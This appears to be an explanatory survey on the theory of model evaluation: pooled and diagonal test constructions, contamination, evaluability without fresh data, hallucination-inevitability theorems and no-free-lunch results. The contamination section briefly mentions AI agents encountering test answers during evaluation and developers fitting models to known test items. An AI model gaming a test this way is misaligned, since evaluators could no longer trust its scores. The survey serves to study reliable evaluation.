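This is weaker than finding one item that every model fails, but the list can serve as a fixed test for any model in M, because the tester doesn't need to know which one will take it.

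The list may need as many items as there are models, and each model may fail only one of them. If a million models each fail only their own item, each scores 99.9999% on the pooled test and 0% on its own adaptive test.

The list can be much shorter if the models' failures overlap. Suppose that, for some random distribution of items, every model fails with probability at least v. Draw k items from it. A particular model passes all of them with probability at most (1 − v)ᵏ, so the expected number of models that pass everything is at most |M|(1 − v)ᵏ. Once this is below 1, at least one list of k items must catch every model. It is enough that

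k > ln |M| / (−ln(1 − v)).

With v = 1/4, 49 items are enough for a million models. Lipton and Young also prove a stronger result, that slightly more than ln |M| / 2ε² items are enough for a list that every model fails at a rate of at least v − ε. For a million models and a margin of five percentage points, that is 2,764 items. If a million models each fail only one item, and each fails a different item, v is at most one in a million and the list needs at least a million items to catch them all.

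Because the formula uses a logarithm, the number of items can be manageable even for very large sets of models, but the set of possible language models is too large for that. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in eight bits, is one of 2 to the power of eight trillion possibilities. Even with v = 1/4, the formula gives about 19 trillion items. If the set contains infinitely many programs, there may be no finite list that works.

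Lipton and Young used pooling to prove that every yes-or-no problem has a fixed test that all small enough circuits do badly on. A circuit is a network of logic gates that takes strings of a fixed length n. Let C be the size of the smallest circuit that solves the problem for every such string. For large enough n and any size s up to C/27n, there is a list of 9s strings on which every circuit of size s gets at least one sixth wrong.

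The proof uses majority votes. Suppose a random choice among small circuits were right on every string with probability clearly above one half. Then a majority vote among a moderate number of them would be right on every string. That vote would be a circuit smaller than C, which is impossible. So there must be a distribution of strings on which every small circuit is wrong nearly half the time, and some short list drawn from it has the same property.

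Taking a majority vote among the four models in the table also changes the result. Only one of them fails any given item, so if the other three give the same correct answer, the vote passes every item. "Every model fails something" is true of the original four models, but not once the developer may combine them. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) applies similar reasoning to randomised classifiers. The developer makes several random draws in advance and always uses their majority verdict. The number of draws needed grows only logarithmically with the number of options the attacker has.

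### How much the tester knows

A tester may know nothing about a model, have its code, or have some level of access in between. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) worked out how large a model has to be to pass tests at four levels of access. Their models predict each person's probability of some outcome, such as surviving for five years after a cancer diagnosis.

Nobody can check such a probability directly, because each patient either survives or doesn't. Dwork and colleagues therefore have the tester try to tell real outcomes from simulated ones, which a computer produces by drawing at random with the predicted probabilities. A predictor passes if, for every testing procedure A in a stated class,

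|Pr[A outputs 1 on real outcomes] − Pr[A outputs 1 on simulated outcomes]| ≤ ε.

They illustrate the levels with a medical board that audits the predictor. In the table, s is the size of the board's procedure written as a circuit, q is the number of queries it makes, and d is the length of a patient's file in bits. O(1/ε²) means at most some constant times 1/ε².

| What the board may use | Size of a predictor that can pass |
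|---|---|
| Patients' files and outcomes, without the predictions | O(s/ε²) |
| The same, with the predictions for those patients | O(s/ε²) |
| Predictions for any patients the board asks about | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| The predictor's code | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

The last row covers procedures whose size grows at most as a fixed power of the combined length of the file and the code. In the first two rows, patients are selected at random, so the selection does not depend on the predictor. A board that can make queries may choose its next patient based on earlier predictions.

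The sizes come from a method for building the predictor. The method starts with any predictor and looks for a procedure in the class that catches it. It then corrects the predictor in the direction the procedure reveals, and repeats. Each correction moves the predictor closer to the true probabilities by at least some minimum amount, so the process ends after O(1/ε²) rounds. But when the procedure makes q queries, the corrected predictor has to contain a copy of the previous one for each query. Its size therefore grows by a factor of about q each round, so ten queries and twenty rounds give a factor of 10²⁰.

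If a common assumption about the difficulty of counting cliques holds, a cleverer method could not avoid this growth in general. (A clique is a group of points in a network that are all linked to one another.) In their proof, Dwork and colleagues arrange the cases in groups of increasing difficulty. The tester checks a hard case by breaking it into easier ones and using the predictor's answers to those. Each test is fast because these answers replace most of the computation the tester would otherwise do, but only a predictor that can solve the hardest problems passes.

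Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores, such as those American courts use, should at least be able to query the software. Their theorem supports this well in principle, since it shows that queries can make a test far more demanding for the same computing effort. It doesn't measure how much queries would reveal about any particular court's software.

A predictor can pass tests that read its code and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible computation can tell the two groups apart. A predictor that gives everyone a 50% chance then passes every feasible test. Reading the code also doesn't guarantee that a tester will find a failure, because for any of the stated classes of procedures, some predictor passes them all, including procedures that examine its code. Such a predictor can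 exist because the tests compare its predictions with what happened to the patients, which the tester cannot change in response to the predictor.

A tester who looks at the model before deciding what to measure may also need more data. In *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) consider tests that assign 0 or 1 to each output, such as whether a piece of code is correct. They measure a model by the largest difference, on any test in a class, between its average result and the average for real data. One fixed sample of real data can be used for every test in the class if the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of outputs on which its tests can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For dimension d, a sample of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² gives an accuracy of ε with probability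 1 − δ.

Even if the VC dimension is infinite, the tester can use the sample to roughly compare two models. The model the tester prefers may be up to three times as far from the real data as the other, plus a small error, and no method can guarantee a smaller factor.

### Models fitted to a known test

These sampling results assume that the developer built the model without access to the sample. A developer who knows the items moves second and can raise the score by fitting the model to the test, whereas fitting the test to the model lowers the score. When the developer moves second, the tester can guarantee only the left side of the max–min inequality. In the four-model table that is 0, because a developer who knows that item 1 is coming will submit model B.

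Contamination occurs when test items get into a model's training data. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a study of machine translation in which contamination greatly inflated scores and larger models were more sensitive to it. In other experiments, training on masked or otherwise altered copies of test items raised scores almost as much as training on clean examples. Removing only exact copies will therefore miss much of the problem.

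Keeping a test set private helps, but *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that this removes only one cause of inflated scores. An AI agent may, for instance, come across the answers while taking the test. Another remedy is to use material that appeared after training, as *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) does by measuring how well models compress newly published text. In its review of earlier work, *Uncheatable Eval* warns that a recent publication date does not by itself make a test clean. A new web page can, for example, repeat an old exercise.

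### Evaluation without fresh data

In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) asks what an evaluator can still learn if the developer had the entire test set. A developer, Lauren, and an evaluator, Evelyn, receive the same n labelled examples, drawn at random from the distribution D on which the model will be used. Lauren may build any model f. Evelyn sees only the model's outputs on the shared examples and must estimate its average score on D.

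Let S be the shared sample, s(f; D) the true score and E(S, f(S)) Evelyn's estimate. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and measure something undesirable, such as the error rate. Talwar calls the score evaluable if Evelyn has a method whose error e(n) shrinks to zero as n grows, where

𝔼_S [ sup_f ( E(S, f(S)) − s(f; D) ) ] ≤ e(n) and 𝔼_S [ inf_f ( E(S, f(S)) − s(f; D) ) ] ≥ −e(n).

𝔼_S is the average over random samples, and sup and inf stand for the models that Evelyn overestimates and underestimates most. The sup and inf are inside the average because Lauren chooses the model after seeing the sample.

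Whether Evelyn can succeed depends on how concentrated D is. A distribution is amenable with the sequence a₁, a₂, … if, for every t, there is a set of at most t inputs such that a random input falls outside it with probability at most aₜ. It is amenable if some such sequence has values that come arbitrarily close to zero. Talwar's example is a collection of Reddit posts with 4.2 billion word occurrences and 3.46 million different words. The 1,000 most common words account for nearly three quarters of the occurrences, the top 10,000 for nearly 93% and the top 100,000 for nearly 99%. The uniform distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1 is not amenable, because every finite set of numbers has probability zero.

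Talwar proves that evaluation without fresh data is possible if and only if D is amenable, apart from trivial cases. Amenability is necessary because two models can both answer every shared example correctly, while one is always right on all other inputs and the other always wrong. Evelyn sees identical outputs from them and must give both the same estimate, which can be close to both true scores only if the other inputs hardly ever occur. In general, if the score can differ by at least τ between good and bad outputs, D must be amenable with aₖ = 2e(k)/τ. For example, if Evelyn can estimate any model's error rate to within five percentage points from 1,000 examples, some set of at most 1,000 inputs must make up at least 90% of D.

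In the other direction, Evelyn splits her examples into two parts. She records the model's outputs on the inputs in the first part and uses the second to estimate how often those inputs occur, counting any input she has not recorded as a failure. Suppose k inputs cover all but a share γ of D. For the error rate on yes-or-no questions, her estimate is within 3α + γ of the truth, except with probability 2δ, if she has

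n = k ln(k/δ)/α + 2(k ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/α²

examples. This is expensive. If there are only 1,000 possible questions, the formula asks for about 790,000 shared examples to get within 15 percentage points with 98% confidence, where about 100 fresh ones would do. The formula is a guarantee against the worst possible developer, who might put the model's errors on questions that happen to be rarer in the sample than in reality. Talwar shows that a cost growing in proportion to k/α² is unavoidable in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors.

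Evelyn doesn't have to assume that D is amenable, because she can estimate from the examples how concentrated it is. If D is spread thinly, her upper limit on the error rate remains valid but is too loose to be useful. A chatbot's prompts are finite texts, which form a countable set, so every distribution of prompts is amenable in the formal sense. The limit's usefulness depends in practice on how quickly aₜ falls.

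For a narrow application, it may fall quickly. Talwar imagines a transit agency's chatbot that passengers often ask for the price of a monthly pass. The test should include that question even if it appears many times in the training data, since a memorised correct answer is just as useful to a passenger. This argument is weaker for general chatbots. Talwar cites an analysis in which more than 30% of real ChatGPT prompts fell into one of 66 kinds of task, but prompts for the same task can be worded differently. The earlier experiments with harmful requests showed that rewording a prompt can change a model's failure rate by many orders of magnitude.

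Extra queries can help when the distribution is too spread out. Talwar lets Evelyn query the model on inputs of her choice and gives her fresh inputs from D without their correct answers. She still needs enough labelled examples to determine the correct rule, because otherwise Lauren could submit a different rule that fits all of them, and Evelyn could not detect it with any number of unlabelled inputs.

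Even when the labels do determine the rule, Evelyn can't establish that the model follows it just by checking that the model is right on the shared examples and nearly always follows some rule of the expected type. A model that has memorised the shared examples and follows a wrong rule everywhere else passes both checks.

Talwar's solution uses a self-corrector, a method from the 1990s for repairing a faulty program's answers by running it on other inputs. In one example, each input is a string of d bits, and the task is to say whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd. To check the model on a string x, Evelyn picks a random string r and flips the bits of x wherever r has a 1 to get a string y. The correct answer for x is "odd" exactly when the correct answers for r and y differ. So she asks the model about r and y, works out what those answers imply for x, and takes the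 majority result over several choices of r.

Memorising the shared examples no longer protects the model, because r and y are almost certainly not among them. If every string is equally likely, a wrong rule gives the wrong answer for about half of them, so the corrected answers will disagree with about half of Evelyn's labels. She also uses the fresh inputs to measure how often the model's direct answers differ from its corrected ones. For this problem, the numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples she needs both grow roughly in proportion to d/α². Her estimate is a valid upper limit on the error rate, but it may exceed the true rate by a constant factor.

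The method depends on knowing what type of rule the correct answers follow, and nobody knows this for most of what people ask chatbots. Talwar compares the method to shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions, which some evaluators already do. In one study, shuffling significantly lowered models' performance on several benchmarks.

Talwar acknowledges that the main negative result assumes a very adversarial developer, and leaves open whether reasonable restrictions on the developer would make evaluation easier. Some evidence suggests that ordinary developers do less damage. Image classifiers scored noticeably lower on newly collected pictures than on established benchmarks, but their ranking stayed largely the same. The theory also takes D as given, so it does not cover attackers, who choose their own inputs.

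## Tests built by contradicting the model (diagonal constructions)

In a diagonal construction, a tester uses a model's code to work out how the model will respond to an item, then writes an answer key that requires a different response. The model is bound to fail, so the failure alone is uninformative. Mathematicians have nevertheless used the method to prove deep results about what programs cannot do. Whether failing such a test reveals a weakness depends mostly on where the answer key comes from.

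### The diagonal table

Suppose four models have each answered the same four yes-or-no questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | no | no | yes |
| Model B | no | no | yes | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Model D | no | yes | no | no |
| Diagonal key | no | yes | no | yes |

The tester takes model A's answer to question 1, model B's answer to question 2, and so on down the diagonal, which gives yes, no, yes, no. The tester then reverses each answer to get the key in the last row. Model A's answers differ from the key on question 1, B's on question 2, C's on question 3 and D's on question 4, so no model matches the whole key. Model D still gets three of the four questions right.

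A fifth model could give the answers in the key and pass. To catch that model, the tester needs a fifth question. If the lists of models and questions never end, the tester can keep adding a question for each model, and the resulting key differs from every row. Georg Cantor used this argument in the 1890s to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others.

A single answer key can make every model on the list fail at least one question, though the question may differ from model to model. But the tester has to know the models' answers before writing the key.

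### A sequence that a predictor always gets wrong

In 2006 Shane Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, applied the method to programs that predict sequences of 0s and 1s. A predictor p reads the digits so far and guesses the next one. It may take as long as it likes, but it must always make a guess. The tester builds a sequence by running the predictor and writing down the opposite each time:

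x₁ = 1 − p(nothing), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on.

Take a predictor that guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. The test makes each digit the opposite of the guess. The predictor starts by guessing 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0. That makes a tie, so it guesses 0 and the next digit is 1. The resulting sequence, 101010…, is simple enough for a child to continue, but the predictor gets every digit wrong.

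Legg's lemma also limits how complicated the sequence has to be. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a sequence or a predictor is the length of the shortest program for it. A program for the tester's sequence needs only a copy of the predictor p and a few lines that reverse its guesses. Hence K(sequence) ≤ K(p) + c, where c is the same for all predictors. So a simple sequence is enough to defeat a simple predictor. Guessing randomly doesn't help the predictor much either, because the tester can estimate its probabilities and choose the less likely digit, so that the predictor does no better than chance.

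The lemma exposes a real fault in the predictor that follows the majority. That predictor ignores alternation, so it would also do badly on other alternating sequences. With a sophisticated predictor, the sequence may have no pattern except that it contradicts the predictor's guesses. Another program can still predict the whole sequence correctly by running the first predictor and reversing its guesses. Legg proves that every computable sequence has a perfect predictor that is at most slightly longer than the shortest program that generates the sequence.

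The lemma is more informative as a step in a larger proof. Say that a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. Suppose some predictor learns every computable sequence of complexity up to n. It never learns the sequence that contradicts it, so that sequence must have complexity greater than n. By the lemma, the predictor's own complexity is therefore greater than n − c. So no short program can learn all moderately complex sequences, even with unlimited time and data. This limit applies to every predictor, whether or not anyone runs a diagonal test on it.

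Legg also constructs a single computable sequence that no predictor shorter than about n bits can learn. The sequence takes roughly n bits to describe, plus a term that grows like log n. A simple sequence can defeat one simple predictor, but a sequence that defeats all predictors up to some length must be about as complex as the longest of them.

### The argument that hallucination is inevitable

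A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible falsehood. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, used a diagonal construction to argue that no language model can be free of this. Their argument has five steps:

1. A language model is a computable function that returns some text for every input text. Training takes it through a series of states, one after each new example.
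2. Every input s has exactly one correct output f(s), where f is a computable function.
3. A model hallucinates with respect to f if each of its states gives the wrong output for at least one input.
4. For every model there is an f with respect to which it hallucinates.
5. This formal world is part of the real world, so hallucination is inevitable for real models too.

The fourth step is the theorem. To prove it, Xu and colleagues list the model's states as rows and all possible inputs as columns, and choose each f(sᵢ) to differ from state i's output on sᵢ. State i has trained only on values of f from earlier columns, which are already fixed, so f can depend on the model without circularity even though the model trains on examples of f. They also choose f(sᵢ) to differ from the outputs of all the states up to i, so that state i fails on every input from sᵢ onwards and the failures are infinite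 in number.

The proof is correct, but the result is trivial for a single finished model. If the model answers "What is 17 times 6?" with 102, we can define f to give 103.

A language model runs on a computer, so it is reasonable to treat it as a computable function. Real chatbots choose words at random, but the construction still applies to them. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for models that output probabilities. In its answer key, every answer to the chosen question is correct except the model's most probable one. If that answer is 102, then "103" and "Tuesday" are both correct answers to the multiplication question, and 102 is a hallucination.

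This shows what is wrong with the fifth step. In ordinary use, "hallucination" means disagreement with the facts. In the theorem it means disagreement with f, and the proof defines f from the model's own answers. People's birthdays do not change when a developer releases a new model. Write f* for the actual facts. The proof establishes

∀h ∃f ∃s h(s) ≠ f(s),

where h is any finished model, but the conclusion about real models requires

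∀h ∃s h(s) ≠ f*(s).

The second statement doesn't follow from the first. Xu and colleagues point out in a footnote that the f in their most general theorem differs from model to model.

Users can ask a model questions whose correct answers depend on that model. For example, Shi and colleagues suggest asking a model for a grammatical sentence that it cannot generate. No person could meet the corresponding request either, so failing it is poor evidence of a defect in language models.

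The theorem does support the narrower conclusion, which Xu and colleagues also draw, that models trained only on input-output pairs will hallucinate if people use them as general problem solvers. "General" here has to mean that any computable function f might be the correct one. No training procedure can handle all such functions, and no-free-lunch theorems set a related limit for finite amounts of data.

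Xu and colleagues concede that their theorem doesn't apply when a model gets information about f from another source, such as a database. A database helps if it contains the correct values of f. Adding a calculator isn't enough, because the combined system is still a computable function and a tester can contradict its answers just as easily. Shi and colleagues prove that a model with access to an oracle can escape hallucination, but they define the oracle to contradict the unaided model, treat whatever it returns as correct, and let the aided model copy it. The aided model is right by definition, so the proof is no evidence that looking things up helps with actual facts.

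### One key for all models, and what it costs

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that a single answer key exists on which every computable language model fails infinitely often. They remark that the most general theorem by Xu and colleagues lets the key vary with the learning procedure. Suzuki and colleagues build their key from an infinite list of all computable models. The correct answer to question i is the first text, in some fixed order, that none of the first i models gives.

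No program can compute this key, because that program would itself be a language model on the list, and the key would have to disagree with itself. So nobody could grade a test with it. In general, no model in a class can compute a diagonal key that defeats the whole class. Xu and colleagues have computable keys for some infinite classes of models, such as those whose running time grows at most as a fixed power of the input's length (polynomial time), but computing a key for that class must take more than polynomial time. Legg's single sequence has to be complex for a similar reason.

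Suzuki and colleagues then prove that infinitely many failures can be harmless. Suppose someone picks the whole number n with probability 1/2ⁿ. Infinitely many numbers are greater than 20, but the chance of picking one of them is about one in a million. In the same way, a model can fail on infinitely many prompts that, even together, hardly ever occur.

Their theorem covers every answer key and every probability distribution over prompts. The learning method memorises the training questions with their answers and returns an empty text for any other prompt. Given enough correct training examples from the distribution, this makes the probability of hallucination as small as desired. It works because, as in Talwar's result, some finite set of texts always accounts for nearly all of the probability.

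"Enough" data can be an absurd amount. With an alphabet of 27 characters, there are more than 4 × 10²⁸ texts of length 20. Suzuki and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with prompt length unless one assumes something about the answer key or the language. They don't suggest that real models need this much data. They argue that if hallucinations are common in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, including limits on computing time, not the diagonal argument. That follows for ordinary use, but their theorem, like Talwar's, does not cover attackers.

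### Abstaining

A model can also avoid false answers by declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3 + 8, and responds "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. A tester could fail it only by marking a correct answer wrong or by counting "I don't know" as an error.

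Xu and colleagues accept that a model which never answers never hallucinates, and add that as soon as a model answers a question outside its training data, it hallucinates in some formal world. But one can choose that world after seeing the answer, so the objection to the original theorem applies here too. If the key always accepts "I don't know", the diagonal construction has nothing to contradict when a model abstains. It is still true that every program has some keys for which it must either abstain or get at least one question wrong. This limits what a model can know, but doesn't force it to state anything false.

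OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) accordingly rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. It compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | Abstained | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading a guess never scores worse than an abstention, which rewards developers for building models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, so that answering raises the expected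 score only if the model is more than t confident. At t = 90%, a mistake loses nine points.

### Keys fixed in advance

Some impossibility results use an answer key that has nothing to do with the model. Kalai and colleagues prove one about base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have had no further training. Consider facts without any pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the training examples give a birthday that appears only once in the data, a base model should hallucinate about birthdays at a rate of at least roughly 20%. More exactly, with probability at least 99%,

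error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of facts that appear once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and those in the data. For birthdays E is 364. With a billion examples and δ = 0, the bound is about 19%. A model can escape it by being badly calibrated, and the program that mostly answers "I don't know" does exactly that. But the tester cannot change anyone's birthday, so errors of this kind are errors about the world.

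Xu and colleagues also list tasks with fixed answer keys, such as writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 50 there are more than 10¹⁵ such strings, and no model that runs in polynomial time can print them all once n is large enough. This is a real limit on the model, though it could reasonably answer that the list is too long.

In other cases the tester designs the question around the model but cannot simply declare which answer is correct, because that depends on what a program actually does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. To test a model on this problem, a tester can write a program D that runs the model on D's own code. If the model answers "stops", D enters an endless loop. If the model answers anything else, D stops. Either definite answer is therefore wrong,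 while "I don't know" is not false but leaves the question unanswered.

### Finding the formulas that a solver gets wrong

No program can solve the halting problem. A theorem in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case* (Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, 2007) applies the same kind of self-reference to SAT, a problem that computers can solve given enough time. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula built from true-or-false variables is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of values makes it true. The formula "(a or b) and (not a or not b)" is satisfiable because it is true when exactly one of the variables is true.

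SAT belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check a proof of a "yes"; for SAT, the proof is the assignment. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which implies that no polynomial-time program solves SAT for every formula. Even so, a solver's errors could be so rare that nobody ever encounters one. Gutfreund and colleagues prove that if P ≠ NP, then for every polynomial-time solver, an efficient procedure can find formulas that the solver gets wrong.

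Let B be the solver, which answers only yes or no. The tester first uses it to build a searcher S that looks for a satisfying assignment:

- S runs B on the formula. If B answers no, so does S.
- If B answers yes, S sets the first variable to false and then to true, and runs B on both shorter formulas. It continues with one that B accepts.
- If B accepts a formula but rejects both shorter versions, S stops and outputs all three. A formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the two versions is, so B must be wrong about at least one of the three.
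- If every variable has a value, S checks the assignment. If it works, S answers yes and prints it. If not, B was wrong about the last formula, and S outputs that.

S never answers yes incorrectly, because it always has an assignment to show. But if P ≠ NP, it must miss satisfiable formulas of infinitely many lengths. Let n be such a length. The tester now turns the solver on itself with the statement:

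φₙ: there is a satisfiable formula of length n for which S does not find a satisfying assignment.

A program can quickly check a proof of φₙ, which consists of the formula and an assignment, by testing the assignment and running S. The statement is therefore itself an NP problem, and a standard method, the Cook–Levin theorem, converts it into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when φₙ is true. The tester runs S on this new formula. There are three possible results:

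- S stops at a contradiction. The tester has at most three formulas, and B is wrong about at least one.
- S answers no, because B rejected the new formula. Since φₙ is true, B is wrong about that formula.
- S answers yes and prints an assignment. This assignment contains a satisfiable formula x on which S fails. The tester runs S on x. It cannot succeed, so either B wrongly rejects x or S stops at a contradiction and outputs at most three formulas that include an error.

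The tester thus always ends up with at most three formulas, including one that B gets wrong. Gutfreund and colleagues show that this lemma holds for any imperfect polynomial-time solver, without assuming P ≠ NP.

The tester uses the solver's answers to find the error, but whether a formula is satisfiable is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on those answers. The result is therefore much stronger evidence of a fault than a mismatch with a diagonal key. It doesn't show how often the solver fails on formulas that people care about, and a different solver may handle these three formulas correctly.

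The procedure also has practical limits. If the solver takes nᵃ steps, the procedure takes about n to the power da², where d is a constant, so doubling the solver's exponent quadruples the procedure's. The tester also may not know which of the three formulas the solver gets wrong. Adam Smith suggested looking for a procedure that outputs a formula on which the solver fails, together with an assignment that satisfies it. Gutfreund and colleagues call this a "dream-breaker". *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* (Vereshchagin, 2011) reports that a later paper found one for randomised programs that search for assignments.

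Gutfreund and colleagues showed that a suitable generator can produce formulas on which a randomised solver that answers only yes or no errs at least 3% of the time. Vereshchagin raised this to nearly one third, allowing the formulas to vary in length. His method runs the solver many times on each of three candidate formulas and more often chooses those on which the solver's answers are most evenly split. One third is the natural limit of this method, because the solver may be wrong about only one of the three formulas.

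### One distribution for every solver

The procedure produces a separate test for each solver. Gutfreund and colleagues also swap the quantifiers and describe one fixed way of generating formulas that causes trouble for every polynomial-time solver, randomised ones included. (The assumption they need here is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.)

To generate a formula of length n, the generator picks a random program from the start of a standard list of all programs, runs it for a limited time, and outputs whatever it prints, padded or cut to length n. For any solver, the list contains a program that finds its errors. As n grows, the generator considers more programs and gives them more time, so eventually it can pick that program and let it finish. If it chooses among 1,000 programs, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking that one. The guaranteed error rate therefore falls towards zero as n grows,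 but it can fall arbitrarily slowly.

The time limit has to grow faster than any fixed power of n, as the quasi-polynomial n^(log n) does. For n = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps, while a solver that takes n³ steps needs a billion. As with the diagonal keys, the test that works against the whole class needs more computing power than the members of the class have.

That makes the fixed generator unsuitable for cryptography. A bank has to produce a hard problem quickly, before it knows what program an attacker will use, and the attacker can then spend far longer on it. Yao's principle would also need one hard distribution for all programs. Gutfreund and colleagues emphasise that their main theorem does not provide a distribution that is both fixed and quick to generate. In their proof the tester runs the solver, so the tester must have at least as much time as the solver does.

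The tester also needs access to the solver's code, which the proof uses to write the formula for φₙ. According to Gutfreund and colleagues, Albert Atserias later found a version for small circuits in which the tester only submits queries and reads the answers.

### Gödel's theorem and Lucas

Philosophers debated tests of this kind long before language models existed. In "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem proves that the human mind is not a machine.

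A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a machine can apply. For any such system F that is consistent and includes enough arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly when F does not prove G. If F proved G, then G would be false, and Gödel showed that a consistent F cannot prove a false G. So F does not prove G, which makes G true. Lucas argued that any machine that produces mathematical truths corresponds to some F. He concluded that a human is not that machine, because the human can see that its G is true and the machine cannot prove it.

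In Lucas's argument, an opponent first specifies a machine, and Lucas then uses Gödel's theorem to write down a sentence, G, that the machine can't prove. A new machine that adds G to the first one's axioms proves G in one step, but it has its own unprovable sentence, and so on. Failing to prove G therefore doesn't distinguish machines from humans, because some machines can prove it.

Lucas also needs to know that F is consistent. Gödel's argument proves only "if F is consistent, then G", and F can prove that as well. It is far from obvious that anybody could establish the consistency of a system complicated enough to match a human mathematician.

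C. H. Whiteley replied in 1962 with a test for Lucas, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he can't consistently assert it, it is true, and everyone else can assert it without contradiction. Hardly anyone would conclude that Lucas is less intelligent than his colleagues, since Whiteley could not consistently assert the same sentence with his own name in it.

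Lucas's conclusion depends on treating one tailored failure as a sign of general inferiority. Whiteley's example is enough to show that this is a mistake, even though Whiteley's sentence differs from Gödel's in two ways. Gödel's sentence is about numbers and has a precise meaning that doesn't depend on who reads it, while it is less clear what it takes for a person to "consistently assert" something. Whiteley's sentence is also close to the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), whereas Gödel's is not paradoxical.

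### Environments that simulate the agent

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by taking actions and receiving numerical rewards from an environment. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that can also run a copy of the agent and base the reward on what the copy would do in another situation.

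In one example, the agent enters a room with a button a quarter of the time and a room without one the rest of the time. When there is a button, the agent gains a point for pressing it and loses a point for not pressing it. When there isn't, the agent's action makes no difference. Instead, the environment checks whether a copy of the agent would press a button if there were one, and takes away a point if it would or adds a point if it wouldn't. An agent that always presses earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points per turn on average, and one that never presses earns +0.5. Four standard learning programs averaged between −0.50 and −0.24 over 100,000 turns, while tossing a coin would have averaged 0.

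Such a test is fairer than a diagonal key in one important respect, because its rule stays the same whatever the agent does and at least one simple policy earns a good score. An agent facing a diagonal key cannot improve by changing its answer, because the key changes with it.

An ordinary learning program never observes what its copy does, so the rewards in rooms without a button seem unrelated to anything it controls. Alexander and colleagues accept this because they want to measure whether an agent takes account of its own hypothetical behaviour. A single environment measures this poorly, since an agent that just happens never to press buttons earns +0.5 without any self-reflection. They therefore propose averaging over many environments, with more weight on simple ones.

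Their scores can also differ between agents that always behave alike. Suppose an environment invents a history in which the agent has just taken action b, and gives one point if a copy of the agent would take action a next. One agent always takes action a. Another does the same, except that it would take action b after exactly this history. Neither agent ever takes action b, so the history never occurs and the two behave identically in every ordinary environment. But the first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0. This difference in scores is irrelevant if the tester wants to know how the agents will behave in ordinary use.

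Hypothetical behaviour does matter when somebody acts on a prediction of it. A shop owner may refuse to hire a cashier who would steal if left alone with the till, even if the owner never plans to leave. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, is a purer case. A reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts the player will take that box alone and leave an open box containing a thousand dollars. By the time the player chooses, the money is either in the closed box or not, so taking both boxes seems to cost nothing. Alexander and colleagues point out that when an environment simulates the agent to make the prediction, the best policy is clearly to take only the closed box.

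The predictor applies the same rule to every player, and any agent whose policy is to take one box will find the million. Some people object that the predictor merely rewards irrational players. That objection would be justified if the predictor emptied whichever box the player was going to choose.

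## No-free-lunch theorems

A diagonal construction contradicts an existing model. No-free-lunch theorems concern an earlier step, in which a learning algorithm, or learner, turns labelled examples into a model. According to these theorems, every learner fails on some task that another learner would succeed on. One must give every conceivable task equal weight to conclude from this, as some researchers have, that no learner is better than any other.

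### The textbook theorem

Suppose every input has the correct label 0 or 1. A learner A receives a sample S of n labelled examples from a distribution D and returns a model A(S). Let err(h) be the probability that a model h mislabels a new input from D. As long as n is less than half the number of possible inputs,

∀A ∀n ∃D [ some f has err(f) = 0, and err(A(S)) ≥ 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 ].

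In *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, Hirata (2025) put the theorem into a form that a computer can check, so the disagreements are about what the theorem means.

Because D comes after A in the formula, the bad distribution can differ from learner to learner. The learner that succeeds on D may be a trivial one that returns f whatever the examples are, and it is right on this task only because f happens to be the correct answer.

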